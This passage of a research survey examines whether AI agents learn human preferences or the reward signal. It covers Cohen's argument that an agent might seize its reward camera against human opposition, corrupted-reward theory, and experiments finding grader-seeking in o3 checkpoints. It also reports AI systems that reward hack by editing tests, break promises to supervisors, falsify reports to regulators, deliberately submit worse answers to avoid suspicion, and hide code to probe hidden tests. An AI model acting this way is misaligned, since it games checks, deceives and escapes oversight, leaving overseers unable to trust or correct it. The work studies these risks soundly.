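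Since the judges were the same throughout, the difference between 50.6% and 58.1% must come from the human model. The judges may partly explain why a large rise in score still produced only a modest preference among real people, but we can't tell from the study how much. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant could learn to game the judges, and they used different judges for their benchmark tests. They also warn that as the assistant changes, it may steer conversations toward situations where the simulated user behaves unrealistically, and then exploit that behaviour.

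An assistant may also learn less about inferring goals than the setup suggests if the simulated user states them outright. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained customer-service and booking agents with cooperative users who gave every detail clearly. Their larger model's success rate rose from 46.7% to 53.9% on one benchmark and from 77.3% to 85.5% on another. When they then replaced about 40% of the user's sentences with "[inaudible]", these rates fell by 12.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

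Standard training with users whose replies arrived incomplete didn't reliably fix this. Telling the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap but hardly changed their success. The agents were bad at recognising what they didn't know, and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. Bao and colleagues got better results when each agent kept notes on what the task needed and what was missing, and training compared attempts in which the notes had reached the same point. Rewarding the agent for accurate notes didn't help, just as rewarding PPO for predicting the house hadn't helped.

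Another difficulty is that nobody knows θ for the chats that developers use to build human models. In Minecraft, the researchers gave each person a house to build and recorded what she did, so they knew the goal behind every action. *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that chat logs record what users say but generally not why they say it. Suh and colleagues had a language model read each conversation and summarise what the user wanted, so the "hidden intent" that their assistant learned to serve was the model's guess.

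Graders also influence how the simulated users behave. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulated user with a language model that scores how hard its messages are to tell apart from a real person's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator rewarded for covering its task may put all the information in its first message. The assistant would then have nothing left to infer. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that developers who make simulated users more lifelike also tend to replace a simple task-success signal with dedicated reward models.

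*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both the simulated user and the judge. Before each message, the simulated user privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, and these ratings serve as the reward. Assistants trained this way performed as well as assistants trained with a separate judge, using less than half the compute. The simulated user learned to produce the ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses about what people in real conversations were thinking.

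To keep the ratings realistic, Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only what a user could notice. This makes sense for a model of a person, but it removes the protection that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted from a judge who knows the task. A coding assistant that hides a bug from the user keeps its high rating, though a hidden test might have caught the bug.

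## Whether evidence can separate the human's preferences from the reward signal

An assistant that hides a bug and still gets a high rating could conclude that the rating is a poor guide to what the user wants, or that the rating was its goal all along. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from reward can't rule out the second conclusion. People give a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may decide that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation could prove it wrong.

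### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen illustrated the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

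The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward perfectly.

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. So evidence can separate the two models, but it supports the one the designers didn't want. The agent hasn't made an error, because what the camera sees does determine the reward, as it did in the bandit with the faulty camera. Here, though, the camera works and the box measures exactly what the designers care about, so they couldn't have avoided the problem by specifying the goal more carefully.

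### Six assumptions

Cohen doesn't claim that every agent would reason this way. The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the models cheaply.
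5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward, even if people objected.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. The last two assumptions make that model dangerous, because the surest way to keep the number the camera reads high is to control the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

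Turner would dispute the assumption about forming hypotheses, since on his account a trained agent may have no concept of reward. Cohen grants that an agent can do well at a narrow task without thinking about what it is trying to achieve, but he doubts that anything could get far more reward than a person without trying to. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. An agent that keeps running right after the coin has moved will do worse than one that checks what to aim for.

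This is a good reply for agents that see a score. Most language models don't see their reward during training, so they can't run Cohen's experiment of holding up a piece of paper and watching the reward change. They would have to reach the proximal model less directly, through many weight updates or from what they have read about how companies train AI.

Cohen says he has designed an agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning. He also describes a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world, all consistent with its past, and judges each plan by the worst of them. It avoids radically new plans because some model predicts they will go badly, and it asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad.

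Whether the agent starts with a strong bias towards the distal model depends on the task. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. Cohen thinks such a program would never consider the longer theory. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. A coding assistant that reads test files and error logs seems closer to the real-world agent, although nobody has measured how strongly a language model favors either model.

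A short-sighted agent also has less reason to run even easy tests. If it cares only about its next five rewards, an experiment takes up much of that time. Cohen suggests making this setup more secure by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it gets before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside the room.

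Learning from human actions instead of rewards doesn't clearly avoid the problem. An inverse reinforcement learner infers the purpose of a person's actions from a recording of them. The actions may have been meant to benefit the person, but they also reliably caused human-like actions to appear in the agent's input, so the agent could infer that this was their purpose. It would then have an incentive to control its input, much as the reward learner has an incentive to control the camera. Cohen adds that this proximal model may be easier to dismiss as implausible from the start. In an assistance game, the designer can exclude it by leaving preferences about the agent's input out of Θ, the set of preferences the human might have, but a neural network has no such set for the designer to edit.

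### Two payments against a 90% belief

A small calculation shows how quickly evidence can turn an agent away from the human's preferences. In this idealised case, the agent sees its rewards, knows what the human wants and what the grader checks, and considers only two hypotheses, though a real network might hold neither.

Suppose the agent starts 90% sure that reward follows the human's wishes and 10% sure that it follows the grader. In most episodes, the same program would satisfy both the human and the grader. Both hypotheses then predict the reward equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief at 90%, even after 10,000 such episodes.

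Then comes a *conflict episode*, in which the human's wishes and the grader call for different actions. The user wants addresses that differ only in capitals to count as one, but the tests count them as two. The agent submits the program that the tests favour and gets paid. If reward follows the human's wishes, this payment is a fluke with probability 0.05. If reward follows the grader, it was certain. The weights become

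0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

so belief in the human hypothesis is 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%. After a second conflict episode like this one, it is 0.00225 / 0.10225, or about 2%.

A stronger prior only delays the drop in confidence. An agent that starts 99.9% sure is still 98% sure after one conflict episode and 71% sure after two, but only 11% sure after three.

The result also depends on treating the two rewards as independent errors. Suppose instead that the human hypothesis allows a 5% chance of one persistent fault in how the tests handle capitals. The first reward still lowers the agent's belief in that hypothesis to 31%, but the second has no further effect, because the same fault would produce both. An agent that expects graders to have persistent faults therefore loses confidence in the human hypothesis more slowly.

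If the developer then notices the fault and corrects the tests, the program that the user wants is rewarded from then on. This refutes the hypothesis that reward follows the *old* tests. But suppose the agent's original 10% was on the broader hypothesis that reward follows whatever currently sets it. That hypothesis predicts every reward both before and after the correction. The human hypothesis predicts the later rewards equally well, so they don't favour either one, and the agent's belief in the human hypothesis stays at about 2% however long the corrected grader runs.

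The agent could also consider a third hypothesis, that the reward was faulty at first but has matched the human's preferences since the repair. This also fits every reward the agent has received, and its predictions would differ from those of "whatever sets the reward" only when the grader next went wrong. Until then, the prior alone determines how the agent divides its belief between these two hypotheses.

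As a related fix, one of Cohen's interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined using a button to tell it. The proximal model would still fit the data with an added condition, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The condition makes the model more complicated, and enough such conditions might make the agent ignore the model. Cohen would like researchers to investigate this fix, but it would work by changing what the agent finds plausible to begin with.

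The agent does learn something about people from the corrected tests, since someone presumably changed them because users want capitals ignored. It could learn very accurately what the user wants and still be nearly certain that its reward depends on something else.

### When the observed reward may be wrong

An agent with a better objective, such as giving the user what they want, might instead treat a reward for the wrong program as a sign of a faulty grader. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied when such an agent could succeed.

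In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward,

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can change the reward in some states and leave it alone in others. For example, a cleaning robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true situation.

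Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world has a mirror world in which the true reward of each state s is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s), and the corruption turns it into the same observed reward. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

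That result isn't surprising, since it covers cases where the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Everitt and colleagues also prove a more troubling result for a much easier problem, in which the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, can reach any state and stay there, and has many states with high true reward available. They consider an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward and a second agent that maximises expected *true* reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. With just two corrupt states, both can do almost as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt, either agent can end up with a reward of 0.01 per step when 1 was available.

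The second agent fails because it settles on whichever state looks best given its prior. Another possible world produces the same observations but makes that state the worst, and the agent can't tell if it is in that world. This is a worst case, and the second agent would do well in many worlds. But corruption isn't likely to be random, because an agent that searches for high rewards will tend to find the states where a fault inflates them.

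The result is also relevant to assistance games, because the second agent has the kind of objective they require. Having the right objective doesn't help much if the only evidence about a state comes from that state.

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If an agent with ordinary feedback observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is.

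With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a report from each state on the rewards of both states. If both reports are (0, 1), the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven reports on the shower are enough, since at most three can be wrong and at least four will be correct and agree. An agent that maximises expected true reward will then lose almost nothing per step in the long run. The training method decoupled approval uses a similar idea.

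Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet them, and so could stories, because a story told anywhere can describe almost any situation.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning falls in between, because a person's action mainly shows which nearby states she prefers. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot move between two rooms. In the second room, the robot always observes the human taking the action that tends to keep them there, yet half the time they end up in the first room. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may want to leave and succeed half the time, while the robot's sensors misreport her action in that room. The robot can't distinguish the two cases, so if it assigns a low probability to faulty sensors, it stays in the second room forever. The example takes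 some effort to construct, and the paper suggests that such robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

For the mailing list, a developer could ask several reviewers who haven't seen the tests whether addresses that differ only in capitalization are duplicates. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets a report, not on which state the report describes. That assumption fits a sensor that fails in the shower but not a misconception that most reviewers share, because the majority would then be wrong wherever the agent was when it got their reports. Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

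An agent can also limit the damage from false rewards without identifying them. A *quantiliser* picks at random from the options with a high observed reward instead of taking the highest. In the easy setting above, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Random choice protects against a rare fault, but not against a grader that gives wrong scores to a whole class of programs.

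### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

Suppose the agent observes the human perfectly, with no faulty sensors or reward signal in between, and knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this knowledge still doesn't determine what she wants.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π is her policy, the agent has to find a pair for which

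p(R) = π.

For any R at all, some planner makes this true. Suppose the user always deletes one of two addresses that differ only in capitals. Each of these accounts predicts all her actions perfectly:

- She wants duplicates gone and acts sensibly.
- She wants to keep every duplicate and always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She values each action for its own sake, and deleting addresses happens to be what she values.

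An assistant that believed the second account would put the duplicates back.

The construction behind the second account works for anyone. If the reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then giving it the reversed reward produces −p(−R) = p(R) = π, the original behaviour. The mirror worlds in the corrupted-reward problem use the same reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour, just as an observed reward may be a corrupted version of the true one, and use the corrupted-reward result to show that the agent's potential losses are just as large.

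Observing the human in more situations can't separate the human's preferences from the reward signal, because each account already covers every situation. This makes the problem worse than the familiar one of a person who walks to the coffee machine either for coffee or to see a colleague, where moving the colleague to another floor would help settle the question.

Preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any such program can also generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. An account that says she wants nothing and just behaves this way adds only a few symbols, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the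 reward also takes only a few symbols, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one that expresses the true account in a single letter.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the trivial ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much participants were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of one of these people would have to include how much she really values the chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

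Armstrong and Mindermann argue against several proposed fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the trivial accounts. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't either, because each trivial account already makes one of them almost empty. Requiring the reward and the planner to be similarly complex would exclude those accounts, but not a combination of them that uses "she wants nothing" in some situations and "she values each action" in others.

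Examining how a person reaches a decision might help show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he will win. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when it expected to win or when it expected to lose. But this works only if we already know what the program's variables represent, and we mostly don't know the equivalent for a human brain.

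The most obvious objection is that people constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. For example, we assume that someone who takes her hand off a hot stove wanted to avoid being burnt. Asking the user what she wants also relies on such an assumption, because her answer is another action, and it helps only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say.

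For many purposes these assumptions are easy to justify. Researchers commonly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often. This rules out a user who always acts against her own interests. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided much of the problem in Minecraft by assigning each person a house to build, though they still had to assume that participants wanted to build it, which seems safe. The assumptions are harder to justify when people make systematic mistakes. If a user keeps accepting buggy suggestions because she trusts the assistant too much, an assistant that models her as noisily rational will infer that she doesn't mind bugs.

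### What priors and design have to supply

A designer who wants an agent to learn from reward has to build the agent to treat reward as evidence of something else. Inverse reward design does this by assuming that a person chose the reward function for its results in training. The designer also has to supply a limit on how the evidence can be wrong, such as a set of situations known to be free of faults. The rewards can't confirm that limit, since a world with faults everywhere could produce the same rewards.

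An agent that learns from human behaviour needs a model of the human, though Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions and enough data will suffice. If the model is wrong, more observations of the same kind may only make the agent more confident in its mistake.

Both kinds of agent may also be able to influence their own evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm then has a reason to tell the user the password. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent can't manipulate it like this, and compares such learning to Bayesian updating. A designer should want this property, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns about the right thing, since an agent could learn a bad grader's criterion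 without influencing it.

This is easier to specify for an ideal agent than for a language model, because nobody writes down a language model's prior over what its reward refers to. Whatever the model has in place of a prior comes from human text, earlier training and the structure of the network, and reinforcement learning then changes it. Developers can choose which conflict episodes appear in training and which action to reward, but no choice of rewards rules out the model learning to "do whatever gets rewarded". They would have to measure whether a model had learned that instead of the human's preferences.

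## What language models follow after reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure this in experiments published in July 2026. They gave copies of the same language model opposite beliefs about what graders reward, then compared their behaviour. Late in one of OpenAI's training runs, whether a model kept a promise depended heavily on which belief it held, but early in the run the belief mattered much less.

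### Why a conflict in the prompt isn't enough

A model that does what the user wants and a model that does what the grader rewards act alike whenever the two match, so a researcher needs a case where they differ to tell the models apart. The easiest way to create one is to describe a conflict in the prompt, as in the test with the odd number and the stray metadata.

Capable models can recognize such tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 concluded that the contrast between user and grader was a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Both models appear loyal to the user, but a model that aimed only to pass tests would do the same, so a reward-seeker that is better at spotting the test will appear more loyal.

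Reading the model's reasoning misses some cases too. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took actions aimed at the grader without reasoning about it.

### Planting a belief

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the conflict into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. Their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and transcripts that present some claim as true. The model then treats the claim much like other information from its training, and has less reason to respond as if it were a trick.

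Most of the claims concerned trivial points of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program. The researchers chose these because neither option is more correct, so little besides the claims would lead the model to favor one.

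The documents attributed preferences about style to four authorities: OpenAI's grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary EU law. The EU law was a control, since a model has little reason to follow it when writing code. In one document, a transcript of a company meeting, a speaker quotes Sam Altman calling double quotes a commitment. The documents never showed an AI system following anyone's preference, because the model might then have copied the behaviour regardless of whose preference it was.

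To compare the grader with users, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one copy of the model on about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and 4,600 in which users prefer loops.
2. They trained a second copy on the reverse, with the grader preferring loops and users preferring comprehensions.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions.

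The *grader gap*, as Højmark and colleagues define it, is

rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where f is the style, G is the grader and D is the other authority. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

### Why the documents need two authorities

The researchers trained several models to please a known authority, to test whether they could identify that authority with the method. The method failed in early experiments, where the documents described only one authority's preference. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

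The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model devoted to its users might reasonably infer that they like comprehensions if graders reward comprehensions.

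A little algebra shows how the contrast helps. It is easiest in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of writing a comprehension. Suppose that believing the grader prefers a style raises the log-odds of using it by *g*, and believing the grader dislikes it lowers them by *g*. Let *u* be the same quantity for users. If the documents mention only the grader, and the model infers with strength *t* that users agree, the two copies differ by

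2(g + t·u).

This can be large even if *g* is zero, so a model that cares only about users looks like a reward-seeker. When the documents give users the opposite preference, the difference becomes

2(g − u),

which is negative for that model.

The researchers also used log-odds when averaging over styles, because percentage points can mislead. An 8-point rise from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by more than five, but one from 46% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.4.

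The gap measures the difference between *g* and *u* but not the size of either, so a model that follows both authorities equally strongly and a model that ignores both would each score zero. The gap also can't show whether something outside the comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, influences the model more than either authority does.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, into three versions that each tried to please one authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader.

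The researchers blame the user-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b, not the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Its gaps did move towards users compared with the original model's. This defence is reasonable, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute value. Small differences between the invented documents, such as one authority being more believable, could also shift the absolute value, but they would affect every checkpoint alike.

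### Over the course of one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a run that trained o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to be more capable, without safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers compared all six pairs of authorities on three points of style, fine-tuning two copies per comparison. They tested the resulting 36 copies per checkpoint on 14 sets of coding tasks.

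On average, the gaps between the grader and every other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues infer that training made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

The flat gaps alone don't establish this. Later checkpoints might absorb invented documents better, which could, for example, double the influence of every authority. If the model initially gave users and leadership about equal weight and the grader a little more, this would widen the grader's gaps and leave the gap between users and leadership near zero. The researchers separately examined whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. They concluded that neither this nor several other explanations adequately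 accounts for the rise.

The trend also varied between tasks. It was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%. Among the ten sets of tasks that the researchers added for this model, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader showed growth with a probability above 95%. These probabilities account for chance in the models' answers, but not for variation between training runs.

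### A promise to a supervisor

A model that uses the wrong kind of quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also ran a version in which the grader's supposed preference was about honesty.

In this task, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish some code, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. One copy of each checkpoint was given text saying that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy was given text saying the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts per copy.

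| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, perhaps because the model already assumed this, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal.

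The 9% copy nearly always kept its promise, even though it had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty may have depended on what it thought the grader wanted, as the 87% copy's dishonesty did, though someone who saw only the honest copy would probably think it had good values.

The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either kind of fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty makes a model think about honesty more, regardless of who the documents say favours it. Both copies were trained on such documents, so the effect should largely cancel when we compare them.

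The same copies then took a test in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. The sensitivity to graders therefore isn't limited to the promise task, though both tests involve a conflict between honesty and finishing a task, as did the documents.

In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that unit tests would fail if it stopped, called its plan deception and went ahead with it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it can't show how often the model reasoned this way.

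### Models trained to cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting faults in the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in that training, so the two models were an independent check on their method.

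On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the grader gap, averaged over the three other authorities, rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Compared with users alone, it rose from 29 to 83 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5. These numbers fit Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more readily.

The invented documents didn't mention editing tests. A habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model's behavior depend on whether an imaginary grader likes loops, so the model seems to have learned something broader from the training. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, had a gap of 33 points. This was much smaller than the reward hacker's gap, but it shows that the tendency to favor the grader is evidently not confined to unfinished checkpoints.

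### What the fine-tuning may have changed

Højmark and colleagues draw conclusions about the original models from experiments on fine-tuned copies. They assume that the invented documents change only the intended beliefs, but their own checks suggest that this isn't quite true.

Before fine-tuning on the documents, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b that had each learned to please an authority chose that authority's preferred action 67–72% of the time when authorities disagreed. Afterwards they chose it 37–46% of the time, which was still about three times as often as they followed either rival. After the fine-tuning, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited the test file in 2% of attempts, no more often than the unmodified model. It still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the unmodified model, by writing a special case into its solution.

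In these cases, the fine-tuning weakened the dispositions the researchers wanted to measure, which would make a gap look too small. But they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they may have missed other side effects.

Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. To see how much the rates vary by chance, the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the results differed by at most six points. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so entirely new documents might produce more variation. Chance variation would not explain a gap of 78 points, but it could explain the 7-point gap with users for the Kimi K2.5 reward hacker.

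Most of the tasks were also short and simple. In more complicated ones, models that could recite the invented facts when asked often failed to recall them while working. A small gap could therefore mean that a model doesn't aim to satisfy the grader or that it failed to recall the documents. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked, and they doubt it will keep working on models that can recognise an implanted belief.

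### Grader awareness in other models

Evidence from other models is less direct. The *system card* for Claude Opus 4.8, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs. According to Højmark and colleagues, this monitoring found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

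For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that look for a particular concept in the activations. The probes showed that the model distinguished environments where it could exploit the grader from those where it couldn't, and that this distinction grew sharper over training. Anthropic then used *steering*, which alters the activations directly, to suppress the representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so this representation, whatever it is, was helping the model to score well.

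Suppressing grader awareness mostly changed superficial behaviour. It reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, some of them not obviously desirable, and Anthropic saw no dramatic increase in bad behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring about Fable 5, because it suggests that the model's good conduct in those tests didn't depend on thinking about a grader. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in training. But when Anthropic made the training environments more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed considerably while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else must also affect those habits.

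A model can reason about a grader without trying to satisfy it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, use the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, an agent asked to repair a program is metagaming if it considers whether a monitor is watching. It may then ignore the monitor or behave better because of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased over o3's training run, while successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments. They consider metagaming broadly useful and not harmful in itself.

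Other models have acted on such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. They also report that during METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Both models evidently reasoned about how someone would check their work, but neither case shows what they would have done with a different belief about the grader, which the invented documents were meant to test.

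### Learned associations with being tested

A prompt that resembles a test may simply activate associations that a language model learned from text about exams, benchmarks and reward models. Psychologists describe a similar problem, *demand characteristics*, in which people in an experiment guess its purpose and behave accordingly, even though they may have no stake in the result. A model could likewise infer what a task measures without having a high score as its goal, and reinforcement learning would strengthen this tendency because it increases reward.

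Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on the same early and late o3 checkpoints fits this account. The share of attempts in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one, even though the training between them targeted only capabilities. Turner's account of how reward shapes a model leads to the same expectation.

Associations might also explain part of the grader gap. Suppose that a coding task triggers an association with the grader's preference in 60% of attempts, with leadership's in 20% and with neither in 20%. The model follows whichever preference is triggered, and when neither is, it writes a comprehension half the time. If only the grader prefers comprehensions, the model writes them in 60% + 10% = 70% of attempts. If only leadership prefers them, it writes them in 20% + 10% = 30%. The gap is 40 points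 even though the model never compares the two preferences.

This happens in at least some attempts. In a transcript from the late o3 checkpoint, the model remembered that graders like single quotes, didn't mention that leadership likes double quotes, and used single quotes. This still counts as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, because a belief about the grader changed what the model did. But it is much less troubling than knowingly siding with the grader against the developer, as the model did in the promise transcript. To tell how common each is, a researcher could look only at attempts in which the model recalls both preferences, although its written reasoning may omit some of what it recalls.

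If associations with tests fully explain the gap, it should shrink when nothing in the prompt resembles a test. The 14 sets of tasks can't show whether it does. Short programming exercises look like tests, and the researchers added the ten further sets partly because they expected such scenarios to elicit more reasoning about grading.

### Split personas

A language model can also behave like different characters in different settings. It might be considerate in conversation but do whatever raises its score when a task looks graded, with no single aim behind both behaviors.

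Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model that fits this picture well. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model did whatever it expected to earn a high reward in the current episode, even if that was harmful, deceptive or plainly against the user's wishes. When nothing in the context suggested reward or grading, it appeared aligned. It also showed no sign of the general malice that researchers have sometimes seen in models trained to misbehave. However, Anthropic deliberately trained this model to hack, so an ordinary model's behavior may differ less between contexts that suggest reward and those that don't.

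In informal reports, some users say that the models that cheat in evaluations almost never cheat in everyday programming, while others regularly see cheating, particularly when they leave a model alone with a long, difficult task. Both could be right if long, unsupervised tasks look more like training.

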